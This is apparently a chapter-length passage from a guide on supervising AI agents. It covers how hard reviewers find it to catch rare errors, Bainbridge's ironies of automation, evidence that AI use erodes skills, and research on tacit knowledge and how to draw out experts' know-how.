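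### Watching for rare errors

The more reliable an agent is, the harder it is to find its errors by watching it. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks every action and flags 70% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Correct actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

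The reviewer catches most of the errors, but only 14 of the 63 flags, or 22%, are real. Correct actions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. If the agent improved until only 2 actions in 1,000 were wrong and the reviewer stayed the same, about one flag in 37 would be real.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that even a sensitive warning system will mostly give false alarms, because collisions are so rare. According to Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), operators often respond slowly or not at all to warnings that are usually false. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse of automation.

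A reviewer who grows tired of false flags may start to approve actions they are unsure about. If they then flagged only 1% of correct actions and 40% of wrong ones, nearly half of their flags would be right (8 out of about 18). The work would feel much more worthwhile, but 12 errors would get through instead of 6.

Employers can also easily misjudge reviewers if they score them by the share of correct verdicts. The reviewer in the table gives the right verdict on 945 actions out of 1,000, but someone who passed everything without looking would score higher, with 980. Employers need to know what share of the errors a reviewer catches and what share of the correct actions they flag by mistake.

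A second reviewer helps less than one might hope. If two people with these error rates worked independently and either could raise a flag, fewer than two errors would get through, but the false flags would nearly double to about 96. And two people who read the same plausible text are likely to miss some of the same errors. It is better to send the reviewer a set of actions in which errors are more common. Suppose a simple rule, such as "changes to bank details and payments over a set limit", picked out 100 actions that contained 15 of the 20 errors. The reviewer would catch 10 or 11 of them and raise only about 4 false flags. More errors would get through overall, about 9 or 10 instead of 6, but the reviewer would have a tenth as many actions to read and could check each one more carefully.

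### Bainbridge's argument, applied to text and code

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising automation is hard, focusing on industrial plants with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can. The human operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, and also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to this role, and that automation makes them worse at it.

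She argues that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

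This applies only partly to AI text and code. A report stays the same while someone reads it, so a reviewer can take a break or look up a doubtful figure. But an agent that keeps asking for permission to do harmless things creates the conditions Bainbridge described. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all such requests, and paid testers let most of the clearly dangerous commands through. The agent waits for an answer to each request, so lack of time didn't keep users from looking closely, and pausing an agent isn't enough to make people pay attention.

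Bainbridge argues that an operator can't check in real time whether a computer controlling a plant is following its rules correctly, because the computer can take more into account and decide faster. At best, the operator can judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should decide which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge concludes that the operator monitoring the computer has "an impossible task".

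This is the weakest step when the output is text or code, because the reviewer rarely has to keep up with the machine and checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A programmer can run tests on code that would have taken days to write. The difficulty remains where no such check exists, as when choosing a report's main finding. The reviewer also needs her own acceptance criteria, because a language model has no written rules she can check its behaviour against.

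Time pressure can also return when an agent produces in an hour what takes a person a day to read, and the unread work piles up. Bainbridge thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. A coding agent could do this by making small changes and giving a reason for each, instead of delivering 5,000 new lines at once.

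The last part of the argument is that operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual but have had little recent practice. Physical skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. The operators also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants depended on people who had learned by working manually, and that later generations would not have their skills.

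Bainbridge described two situations in which taking over is easier. A process can shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap, and the operator has time to work out what is happening if the process can be left for several minutes. Work on most documents and much code meets these conditions. A developer can stop an agent, go back to an earlier version and spend an afternoon reading. Taking over is harder when an agent answers customers, moves money or runs a live service, because stopping it may be expensive or come too late.

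Extra time to read will not help a developer who never learned to debug. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, novices recovered from trouble much less often than experts, although they could usually take as long as they liked. For text and code, the slow loss of skill is therefore the most serious part of Bainbridge's argument.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as the faulty component in a system. No procedure or design covers every situation, and systems work largely because people adapt to what the designers did not foresee. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each heart operation so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker argue from examples and don't measure how often such adaptations help. But their argument is a good reason not to reduce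 the job of reviewing AI output to a fixed checklist, since the list will omit errors nobody expected.

### Whether using AI weakens the skill to check it

Beginners may never learn to do the work they delegate to AI, and experienced people may forget skills they no longer practise. There is some evidence for both.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI assistance affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with a Python library, a collection of ready-made code, that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to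 chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write or debug their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it about concepts or had it explain its code averaged 65% or more. They chose these approaches themselves, so the better scores may come from people who were keener to learn. The trial was also small and short. A quiz given minutes after the task can't measure what people would remember after months of work, and the assistant answered questions in a chat, whereas current agents do the whole job. But because the trial was randomised, it is still good evidence that AI help can reduce what beginners learn from a task.

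The evidence on experienced people comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they used AI for some colonoscopies and found adenomas in 22.4% of those they did without it.

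A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study was not randomised, so patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Or they may have kept their skill but become used to the system pointing out growths, and searched less carefully when it was off. Doctors could recover from that dependence much faster than from forgetting, but growths missed in the meantime would still harm patients.

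Neither study measured how well people check AI output. The programmers answered questions about code, and the doctors worked without AI. Someone who is worse at debugging or finding adenomas will probably also be worse at noticing when an AI has missed a bug or an adenoma, but no one has shown how much worse.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, offer a theory of what may happen over a longer period. In their mathematical model, a person has a skill level θ and delegates a share p of their tasks, both between 0 and 1. They change over time at these rates:

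dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Here a is the AI's skill, Δ is how strongly the person's skill fades without practice, and κ is how quickly the person changes their habits. In the first equation, practice raises the person's skill and delegation lowers it. In the second, (1 − θ)² is the loss from the person's mistakes and (1 − a)² is the loss from the AI's, so people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do.

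If the share of delegated work, p, never changed, skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ set to 2, Huang and Vishnoi's default, someone who always delegated 10% of their tasks would settle at a skill of 0.82, and someone who delegated half would settle at 0.33. When people instead adjust how much they delegate based on results, losing a little skill makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more and lose more skill. Eventually, almost everyone either does all the work and becomes fully skilled or delegates everything and loses the skill entirely.

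Small differences at the start can decide which of these outcomes occurs. Suppose the AI's skill and the person's initial skill are both 0.5. Someone who starts by delegating slightly less than a third of their tasks will become fully skilled, while someone who starts slightly above a third will lose the skill. If both skills are 0.8, the threshold falls to 11%. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, for a given starting point, a better AI never makes the low-skill outcome less likely.

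In this model, people can lose their skill without trusting the AI too much. They correctly compare its results with their own and delegate when it does better. Well-calibrated reliance can therefore reduce a person's ability to calibrate their reliance later.

The model is theoretical, and some of its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi assume that someone who keeps practising will eventually become perfect, so permanent delegation to an imperfect AI must turn out worse in the long run. If the AI were always available and better at the task than any person will ever be, losing the skill might do little harm beyond leaving people unable to check the AI's work. The main version also holds the AI's skill constant, while the skill of current systems is far from constant. Huang and Vishnoi found a similar pattern when they let people in the model learn from the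 AI or misjudge its performance, but they do not claim that their equations describe real people accurately.

### Countermeasures

Warning people about automation bias is the easiest response but probably not very effective. Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, and the consultants who received an overview of prompting did worse on the brand case than those who had GPT-4 without the overview.

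Pay and feedback work better. In the last of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the share of faulty advice people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, though they still accepted most of it. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Most people at work also learn much later that an AI misled them, if they ever find out.

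To prevent the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The equivalent for AI work would be to do some tasks without AI, such as one report in ten. Practice maintains skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model, which gives a theoretical reason to expect this to help, but no trial yet supports it for AI text and code. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that beginners could also ask the assistant for explanations and write the code themselves, but this too needs an experiment that assigns people to one approach or the other.

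Planting known errors in the work, as the employer could do with the recruiter's rejections, would give reviewers some of the feedback they usually lack. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An employer can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and showing them afterwards which ones they caught. The employer can also use the results to estimate how many real errors get through, but needs a fair number of planted errors for the estimate to be useful. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

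## What tacit knowledge is and how far it can be put into words

A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors may not be able to explain how she noticed them. If she could, a colleague could learn from the explanation and an AI agent could apply it to its own drafts. Judging work, like doing it, is partly a tacit skill, and people can hand it over in writing only as far as they can explain it.

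In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A bookkeeper knows that a part-payment reduces the balance on an invoice. She also knows how to sort out a ledger when a customer has paid three invoices with one transfer and got the total wrong. Ryle argued that know-how is more than knowing facts and consulting them. Someone can recite every principle of chess and still play badly, and a good cook may never have read a recipe.

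The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" and summed up the idea in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a friend in a crowd but can't list the features they recognised her by. Polanyi's remark doesn't explain why people can't tell, and the reason matters to anyone who wants to write the knowledge down.

### Why knowledge stays unspoken

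Sometimes knowledge goes unstated because nobody has asked for it. A bookkeeper may know that one supplier sends every invoice twice, and would say so if the subject came up. In other cases the expert can't report what she knows, as when an invoice looks wrong to her before she can say why. And some knowledge may be impossible to convey in any statement. Even a complete description of cycling wouldn't enable a beginner to ride a bicycle.

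The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what makes it hard to explain. "Relational" tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people deal with one another, for example when they keep secrets, explain badly or don't realise that a detail matters. "Somatic" tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on how human bodies and brains work. "Collective" tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life, as cyclists do when they learn how much room drivers in their city expect them to leave.

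| Why it stays unspoken | Example | Closest kind in Collins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has asked | A supplier sends every invoice twice | Relational |
| The expert can't report it | An invoice looks wrong before she knows why | Relational or somatic |
| No statement could convey it | Balancing on a bicycle, or how firmly to chase a late payer | Somatic or collective |

The two divisions don't line up exactly, because an expert's silence about a cue can have different causes. Commoncog, a website about expertise in business, counts knowledge as relational if its owner has overlooked its importance. In principle, people can put all relational knowledge into words, but Commoncog points out that researchers who study experts often need weeks or months to do it. Collins found an example in the 1970s among British scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser. One of the wires had to be short. Some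 scientists with a working laser didn't know this because they had copied a layout in which it was short, but once somebody worked it out, they could explain it to others in one sentence.

Collins thinks that scientists can describe how a cyclist balances and that engineers can build a machine from the description, although a learner could not use it while riding. So it may be possible to specify a skill for a machine even when it can't be put into words for a human reader. Collins is more doubtful that collective knowledge can be specified for a machine, because what counts as the right behaviour keeps changing with the group.

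### How fire commanders decide

Much expert skill consists of recognising situations. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about an unusual incident that had demanded expertise. Across 156 decision points, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew a typical response in more than 80% of cases. The researchers found signs of a side-by-side comparison of options in less than 12%. According to Kahneman and Klein, they had expected commanders under time pressure to compare just two options.

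Klein and his colleagues called this the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. Recognise the situation as an example of a familiar type.
2. Take the first plausible option that comes to mind.
3. Simulate it mentally to see whether it would work here.
4. Act on it if it would, and adjust it if it has a flaw. If adjusting it is too difficult, go on to the next most plausible option.

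Suppose a commander arrives at a kitchen fire and recognises it as a kind that a crew can fight from inside. She imagines sending the crew through the front door, realises that the hose would have to go around two corners, and chooses the side door instead. She has made a good decision without ranking a list of options.

This evidence comes from the officers' memories, and because they rarely thought of themselves as choosing between options, the researchers had to infer the alternatives. But the interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for other explanations only when they found no sign of it, which should have made the model harder to confirm. Kahneman and Klein report that later researchers found the same pattern in military command and the management of offshore oil installations.

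Under this model, an expert can probably explain some parts of a decision more easily than others. Simulating and adjusting a plan are deliberate, so the commander can probably describe the hose and the two corners. Recognition is automatic, so she may not know what prompted it. Kahneman and Klein argue that if her recognition is reliable, there must be valid cues that someone could in principle specify, even if she doesn't know them.

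The nurses who could sense infections in newborn babies couldn't at first describe how they did it. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

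The number of patterns experts recognise is another obstacle to putting their knowledge into words. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Even at a minute each, writing down 50,000 would take more than 800 hours.

### The regress argument

Some philosophers think that writing everything down is impossible in principle, however much time the writer has. Their argument runs as follows:

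1. A rule does nothing until someone applies it to a case.
2. Applying it takes judgment about whether and how it fits the case.
3. To put that judgment into words, one would need a further rule.
4. Someone would have to apply the further rule too, which takes more judgment, and so on without end.

Suppose the bookkeeper writes, "Query any unusually large payment." A trainee asks what counts as unusual, so the bookkeeper adds, "more than twice the supplier's average". But a new supplier has no average, and another supplier's January invoice always covers the whole year. The bookkeeper can write a rule for each case, but each new rule will raise more questions. Ryle used a similar regress to argue against the idea that intelligent action always begins with considering a principle. People can consider a principle well or badly, so considering it intelligently would first require considering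 another principle.

The argument shows that rules can't supply all the know-how needed to follow them. But it doesn't identify any particular piece of knowledge that nobody can state, since the bookkeeper could answer every question the trainee asked. The argument also applies to the simplest instructions. "Boil the egg for six minutes" only works for someone who can tell when water is boiling, but nobody concludes from this that how to boil an egg can't be put into words.

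Instructions therefore only need to be enough for a recipient who already has some competence. The regress ends when the recipient can do what the next instruction says without further explanation. It ends the same way in a conventional computer program, because the processor carries out each basic operation without interpreting it. Whether someone can put a skill into words depends on who or what will read them.

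Training on a vast amount of text gives a language model a wide vocabulary, the textbook rules of most professions and a rough sense of what people mean by "unusually large". So it can do something sensible with the bookkeeper's first instruction, which a payroll program could not use.

The model doesn't know this firm's history or anything that people have only said aloud or noticed on the spot. A new colleague doesn't either, but can pick these things up over several weeks by watching and asking questions. Models also perform unevenly and are sensitive to wording, so an instruction that has worked for every trainee may still fail with a model. The only way to find out is to try it on real cases.

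### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, long before most people can see any difference. Professional chick sexers look at a bump about the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. The skill has therefore become a favourite example of knowledge that nobody can put into words.

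For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in a set of pictures. They then saw for themselves that the bump he had circled was convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it was correct.

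They put the rule on a single sheet of instructions, with drawings, that took about a minute to read. Readers were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. A male's bump would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's would look flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

Novices sorted 18 pictures by sex, half of them showing males. They got 60.5% right before reading the instructions, a little better than guessing, and 84% afterwards. Another 16 people took the test twice without instructions, and their scores fell from 59% to 54%, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. The instructions also changed which pictures the novices found hard. The correlation between the novices' and professionals' picture-by-picture scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

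The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types. The professionals had never worked from pictures, and they could not press on the bump to see it change shape. Weighting the results by how common each type is gives 90% for the instructed novices and 84% for the professionals. On live chicks, the professionals reported a best accuracy of 99.4%, at about 960 birds an hour.

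The gap between 90% and 99.4% is large in practice. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error, so they needed to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. Per thousand birds, a sexer with 99.4% accuracy would earn $7.84, while a novice at 89.8% would owe about $27.

Biederman and Shiffrar's rule put a large part of the visual skill into instructions that take a minute to read, but it didn't cover the handling or the rare types. The professionals said they needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and a few more years to learn the rare types. None remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types could shorten those years too, though they didn't test one.

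The case also shows why an expert's claim to have no explanation is weak evidence that none exists. Some chick sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy". These words don't help a beginner who doesn't know where to look. Experts may not think to mention this because they have looked there millions of times.

### The bread-making machine

In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argue that organisations can turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Their best-known example is a home bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita developed in the 1980s. The prototypes kneaded dough badly, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She and the engineers added ribs to the inside of the machine so that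 it did something similar, and it sold very well. Nonaka and Takeuchi conclude that the baker's tacit knowledge had become explicit, as part of the machine and its manual.

In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) compared what people did when making bread with and without a machine. They distinguished "mimeomorphic" from "polimorphic" actions. DevelopSense, a software-testing site, explains that mimeomorphic actions are ones people want to do the same way every time, such as a golf swing. Polimorphic actions vary with the social situation, as a greeting does. Collins and Ribeiro found that the machine copied only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. Otherwise, its success depended on people the baker would not have needed.

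A baker can feel that the dough is too wet and add flour. The owner of a bread machine instead measures the ingredients exactly, buys flour that a mill has already made consistent, and throws away any loaf that fails. She also decides whether her family would like this kind of bread, a judgment a baker has to make for his customers.

Both sides are partly right. "Twist the dough as you stretch it" puts into words a movement learned by watching the baker, who had not mentioned it, and engineers used the instruction to build a working machine. But Tanaka learned to see the movement by working beside the baker. Gourlay, who reviewed the evidence for the theory, notes that Nonaka used this story to illustrate how tacit knowledge passes from person to person without becoming explicit. We also can't tell from the machine's success how much of the baker's knowledge went into it, because the owners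 supplied some of what was missing.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose an agent writes good customer reports from an expert's written instructions, but a manager quietly corrects two or three things in each report before sending it. Her employer may believe the instructions contain everything the agent needs until she is away and the reports go out uncorrected. A fairer test would be to have someone who doesn't know the expert's work judge the uncorrected reports.

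### When experts give the wrong reasons

Even an expert who explains a judgment fluently may be wrong about what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

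People can also miss what helped them solve a problem. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then quickly thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third said the swinging cord had given them the idea. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

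Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who explain a judgment often rely on a general theory of what ought to cause such judgments rather than a memory of what caused theirs. In one experiment, people read a job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview. They then rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Their accounts matched the real effects closely for ratings of her intelligence (a correlation of 0.94), but not for ratings of how much they liked her (−0.31). Other people, given only a brief description of each fact, guessed much the same effects, so the raters' explanations probably didn't come from introspection.

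Training gives professionals theories about how they make their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson cite studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers that compared the weight they said they gave each factor with the weight their decisions implied. All the studies found serious discrepancies, though most also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson think the agreement arose because the professionals remembered the rules they had learned. An expert who tries to explain her judgment may therefore repeat textbook rules, which a language model has probably already learned, and leave out whatever she knows beyond them that makes her judgment better.

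These findings don't justify ignoring what experts say. Critics have disputed the statistics in some of the experiments, and Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They accept that people can report accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Most participants were students or shoppers making unfamiliar choices, so their mistakes may not be typical of people describing work they do every day.

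A sensible approach is to treat an expert's account as a hypothesis and check it against cases. If the bookkeeper says she queries payments because of their size, one can check whether size predicts which of last year's payments she queried. Interviewers who study expertise ask about particular incidents partly for this reason. An account may also be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how the expert thinks. Chick sexers said they matched birds to remembered types as well as looking at the bump, so the one-page rule may not be how they decide. The rule still worked for the novices, which is usually what matters to someone delegating a task.

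### Polanyi's paradox and learning from examples

For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to state every step of a task before a machine could do it. This made it hard to automate tasks that people performed without knowing the rules, a problem Autor (2024) calls "Polanyi's paradox" in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. It helps explain why computers replaced many clerks and production workers, whose tasks followed explicit rules, but not doctors, managers or cleaners. Cleaning requires little formal training, but nobody could write out rules for tidying that would work in any room.

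Machine learning gets around the problem because a program can adjust itself to match examples without anyone stating the rule. Suppose a simple program has to sex chicks from two measurements of the bump, its roundness r and its size s, each between 0 and 1. It calculates a score, w₁r + w₂s, and converts the score into a probability that the chick is male:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−score))

The weights w₁ and w₂ start at zero, so the program's estimate p for the first chick is always 50%. After each chick, the program receives the right answer y (1 for a male, 0 for a female) and adds (y − p) times each measurement to that measurement's weight.

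If the first chick is a male with a roundness of 0.8 and a size of 0.4, the weights become 0.4 and 0.2. If the second is a female with a roundness of 0.1 and a size of 0.6, the program gives a 54% chance that she is male, and the correction changes the weights to about 0.35 and −0.12. The program now treats roundness as a sign of a male and no longer treats size as one. Two examples prove little, but thousands would make the weights much more reliable. Someone still had to decide to measure roundness here, whereas modern neural networks, which have vast numbers of weights, can learn what to look for from the raw image.

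Autor concludes that AI is "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* still treats such knowledge as a barrier, arguing that generative AI cannot capture it because these systems learn from documented data. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can’t replicate the experienced executive’s gut instinct* (2026) points to a Forbes article that cites Autor's own research for a similar conclusion.

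The Brookings argument is too strong, because documents contain the products of skill as well as descriptions of it. A tactful letter to a late payer demonstrates tact even if it never mentions it, and a model that has learned from many such letters can write one. But the argument holds for knowledge that leaves little trace in documents, such as how a sick baby's skin feels or what a supplier said on the phone.

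Learning from examples also has drawbacks that a written rule avoids. If the answers in the examples are an expert's judgments rather than real outcomes, the machine will learn the expert's mistakes too. A model trained on Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates would have learned to predict his opinion of them rather than their performance. Because the machine stores what it has learned as numbers, its users also can't read and correct its rule as they could the instruction sheet for chick sexers.

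An expert who can't explain what makes a report good can still give a model twenty good reports to imitate. But those reports will also share features that have nothing to do with their quality, such as length or a favourite phrase. The good reports alone don't show which features matter, so the expert also needs to supply some bad reports for contrast or describe at least part of the difference.

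## Interview and observation methods for eliciting expertise

Experts who are asked how they do a task usually leave out much of what a beginner or an AI agent would need. Researchers have developed better ways to draw out what experts know, through interviews, observation or analysis of decisions, and call this knowledge elicitation. Cognitive task analysis is a family of these methods for identifying the cues, decisions and strategies behind skilled work. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) cites a review that found more than 100 cognitive task analysis methods, but a handful cover most of the useful ideas.

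### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching colonoscopy to junior doctors. They told the surgeons to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. A researcher then went through the recordings with the surgeons and asked what they had been deciding at each stage. From these interviews, the team made a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as how hard one can push the scope without harming the patient. The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

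| | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers, yet even the most thorough of them left out half of the "how" and more than half of the decisions.

Experts in other procedures did no better. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) examined three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the neck that lets a patient breathe. The experts omitted 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps, and explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary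 shunt in the femoral artery. Surgeons who did this without a structured interview omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

Sullivan and colleagues think the surgeons had lost conscious access to many steps through years of practice, though some steps may just have seemed too obvious to mention. In the cricothyrotomy study, experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps when they recalled the procedure freely and 31 when an interviewer prompted them. The second attempt added 11 of the 26 missing steps, or about 42%, and the 15 still missing give some idea of how much the experts could not recall. Some of the gain may come simply from trying again, since no group made a second attempt without prompts.

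Clark and colleagues report a larger benefit. Their structured interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than free recall did. But they interviewed only one surgeon this way, and although they chose the surgeon at random, he or she may have been unusually articulate.

The percentages in these studies depend on what the researchers put on their lists. In the colonoscopy study, the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so anything they mentioned only in an interview counted as an omission from their teaching. The research teams also overlapped. Still, the studies cover three different procedures, and experts left out most of the decisions in all three.

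Part of the problem is that "How do you do this?" invites a general procedure, so the expert describes a typical case and leaves out the exceptions, which are often where the skill matters. The question also lets the expert decide what to mention. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification*, a catalogue of methods, lists the output of a "tutorial interview" as "Whatever expert teaches!"

### Starting from a real incident

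Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s to get around this problem. The interviewer asks about one real event, for up to two hours, and goes through it several times:

1. Choose an incident in which the expert's skill made a difference.
2. Let the expert tell the story, then build a timeline together. Mark each point where the expert's view of the situation changed or they could have acted differently.
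3. At each of these points, ask what the expert saw or heard, what they took it to mean and what they were trying to achieve.
4. Ask what would have changed the decision.
5. Ask what a less experienced person would have missed or got wrong.

Steps 3 to 5 produce most of the new knowledge. A fire commander telling the story might say only that she pulled her crew out. If the interviewer asks what she noticed just before that, she may remember that the floor felt hot. If he asks what would have made her keep the crew inside, she has to say how hot a floor must be before she pulls a crew out.

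Militello (1995) used the method in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewing 19 neonatal intensive care nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the infants who develop it. Each nurse described a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease. The interviewer then asked for a case in which she had wrongly suspected it and one in which she had missed it. These extra cases matter because nearly every early sign of the disease appears at some point in an infant's stay in intensive care. An interviewer who collected only successes would list signs that are just as common in false alarms.

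Nursing textbooks listed the signs of the disease, often without indicating which came early. Militello used the interviews to sort them into early digestive signs (such as a swelling belly), signs of infection (such as a change in colour) and late digestive signs (such as a hard abdomen). She also worked out how nurses combined them. An experienced nurse who sees one or two early digestive signs looks for more. If two or more occur with signs of infection, the nurse will usually alert a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can stop feeding the infant. Any late sign means the infant needs immediate attention.

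To her surprise, Militello found few differences between nurses with about ten years in intensive care and those with about two. Two years may be enough to learn this skill, or five less experienced nurses may have been too few to show a difference. If two years is enough, an employer doesn't always need to take up its most senior person's time.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the critical decision method with nurses who could sense infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. Of the 70 cues the nurses described, 25 did not appear in the medical or nursing literature. Interviews like these can supply knowledge that is missing from textbooks and from language models trained on them. But a cue that is missing from the literature could also be a mistake. Militello later reported that a separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific,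 but nurses with similar training might share the same false beliefs. Counting how often each cue came before an infection would be a better test.

The method misses routine work, because people remember dramatic events. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* instead showed anaesthesia staff charts of ordinary busy situations, such as preparing a patient while colleagues interrupt, and asked how they would handle them. Anyone planning to delegate routine work to an AI system should ask about ordinary cases too, since they will make up most of the system's work.

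### A simpler set of methods

Beginners at critical decision interviews struggle to get a good incident out of the expert, and often start probing before the timeline is clear. The US Navy wanted a method its instructors could use without training in psychology, so Militello and Robert Hutton developed applied cognitive task analysis, which they published in 1998. An interviewer can use any of its three parts alone.

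The task diagram takes 20 minutes or less. The expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which ones need difficult thinking. For a monthly sales report, the steps might be collecting the figures, checking them, choosing the main finding and writing it up. If the expert marks only the checking and the choice of finding as hard, the interviewer can spend the rest of the interview on those.

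In a knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for short examples of different aspects of expertise instead of one long story. They might ask about a time when the expert spotted something others missed, used a trick of the trade, had to improvise or realised that the equipment was misleading. For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a beginner would find this hard.

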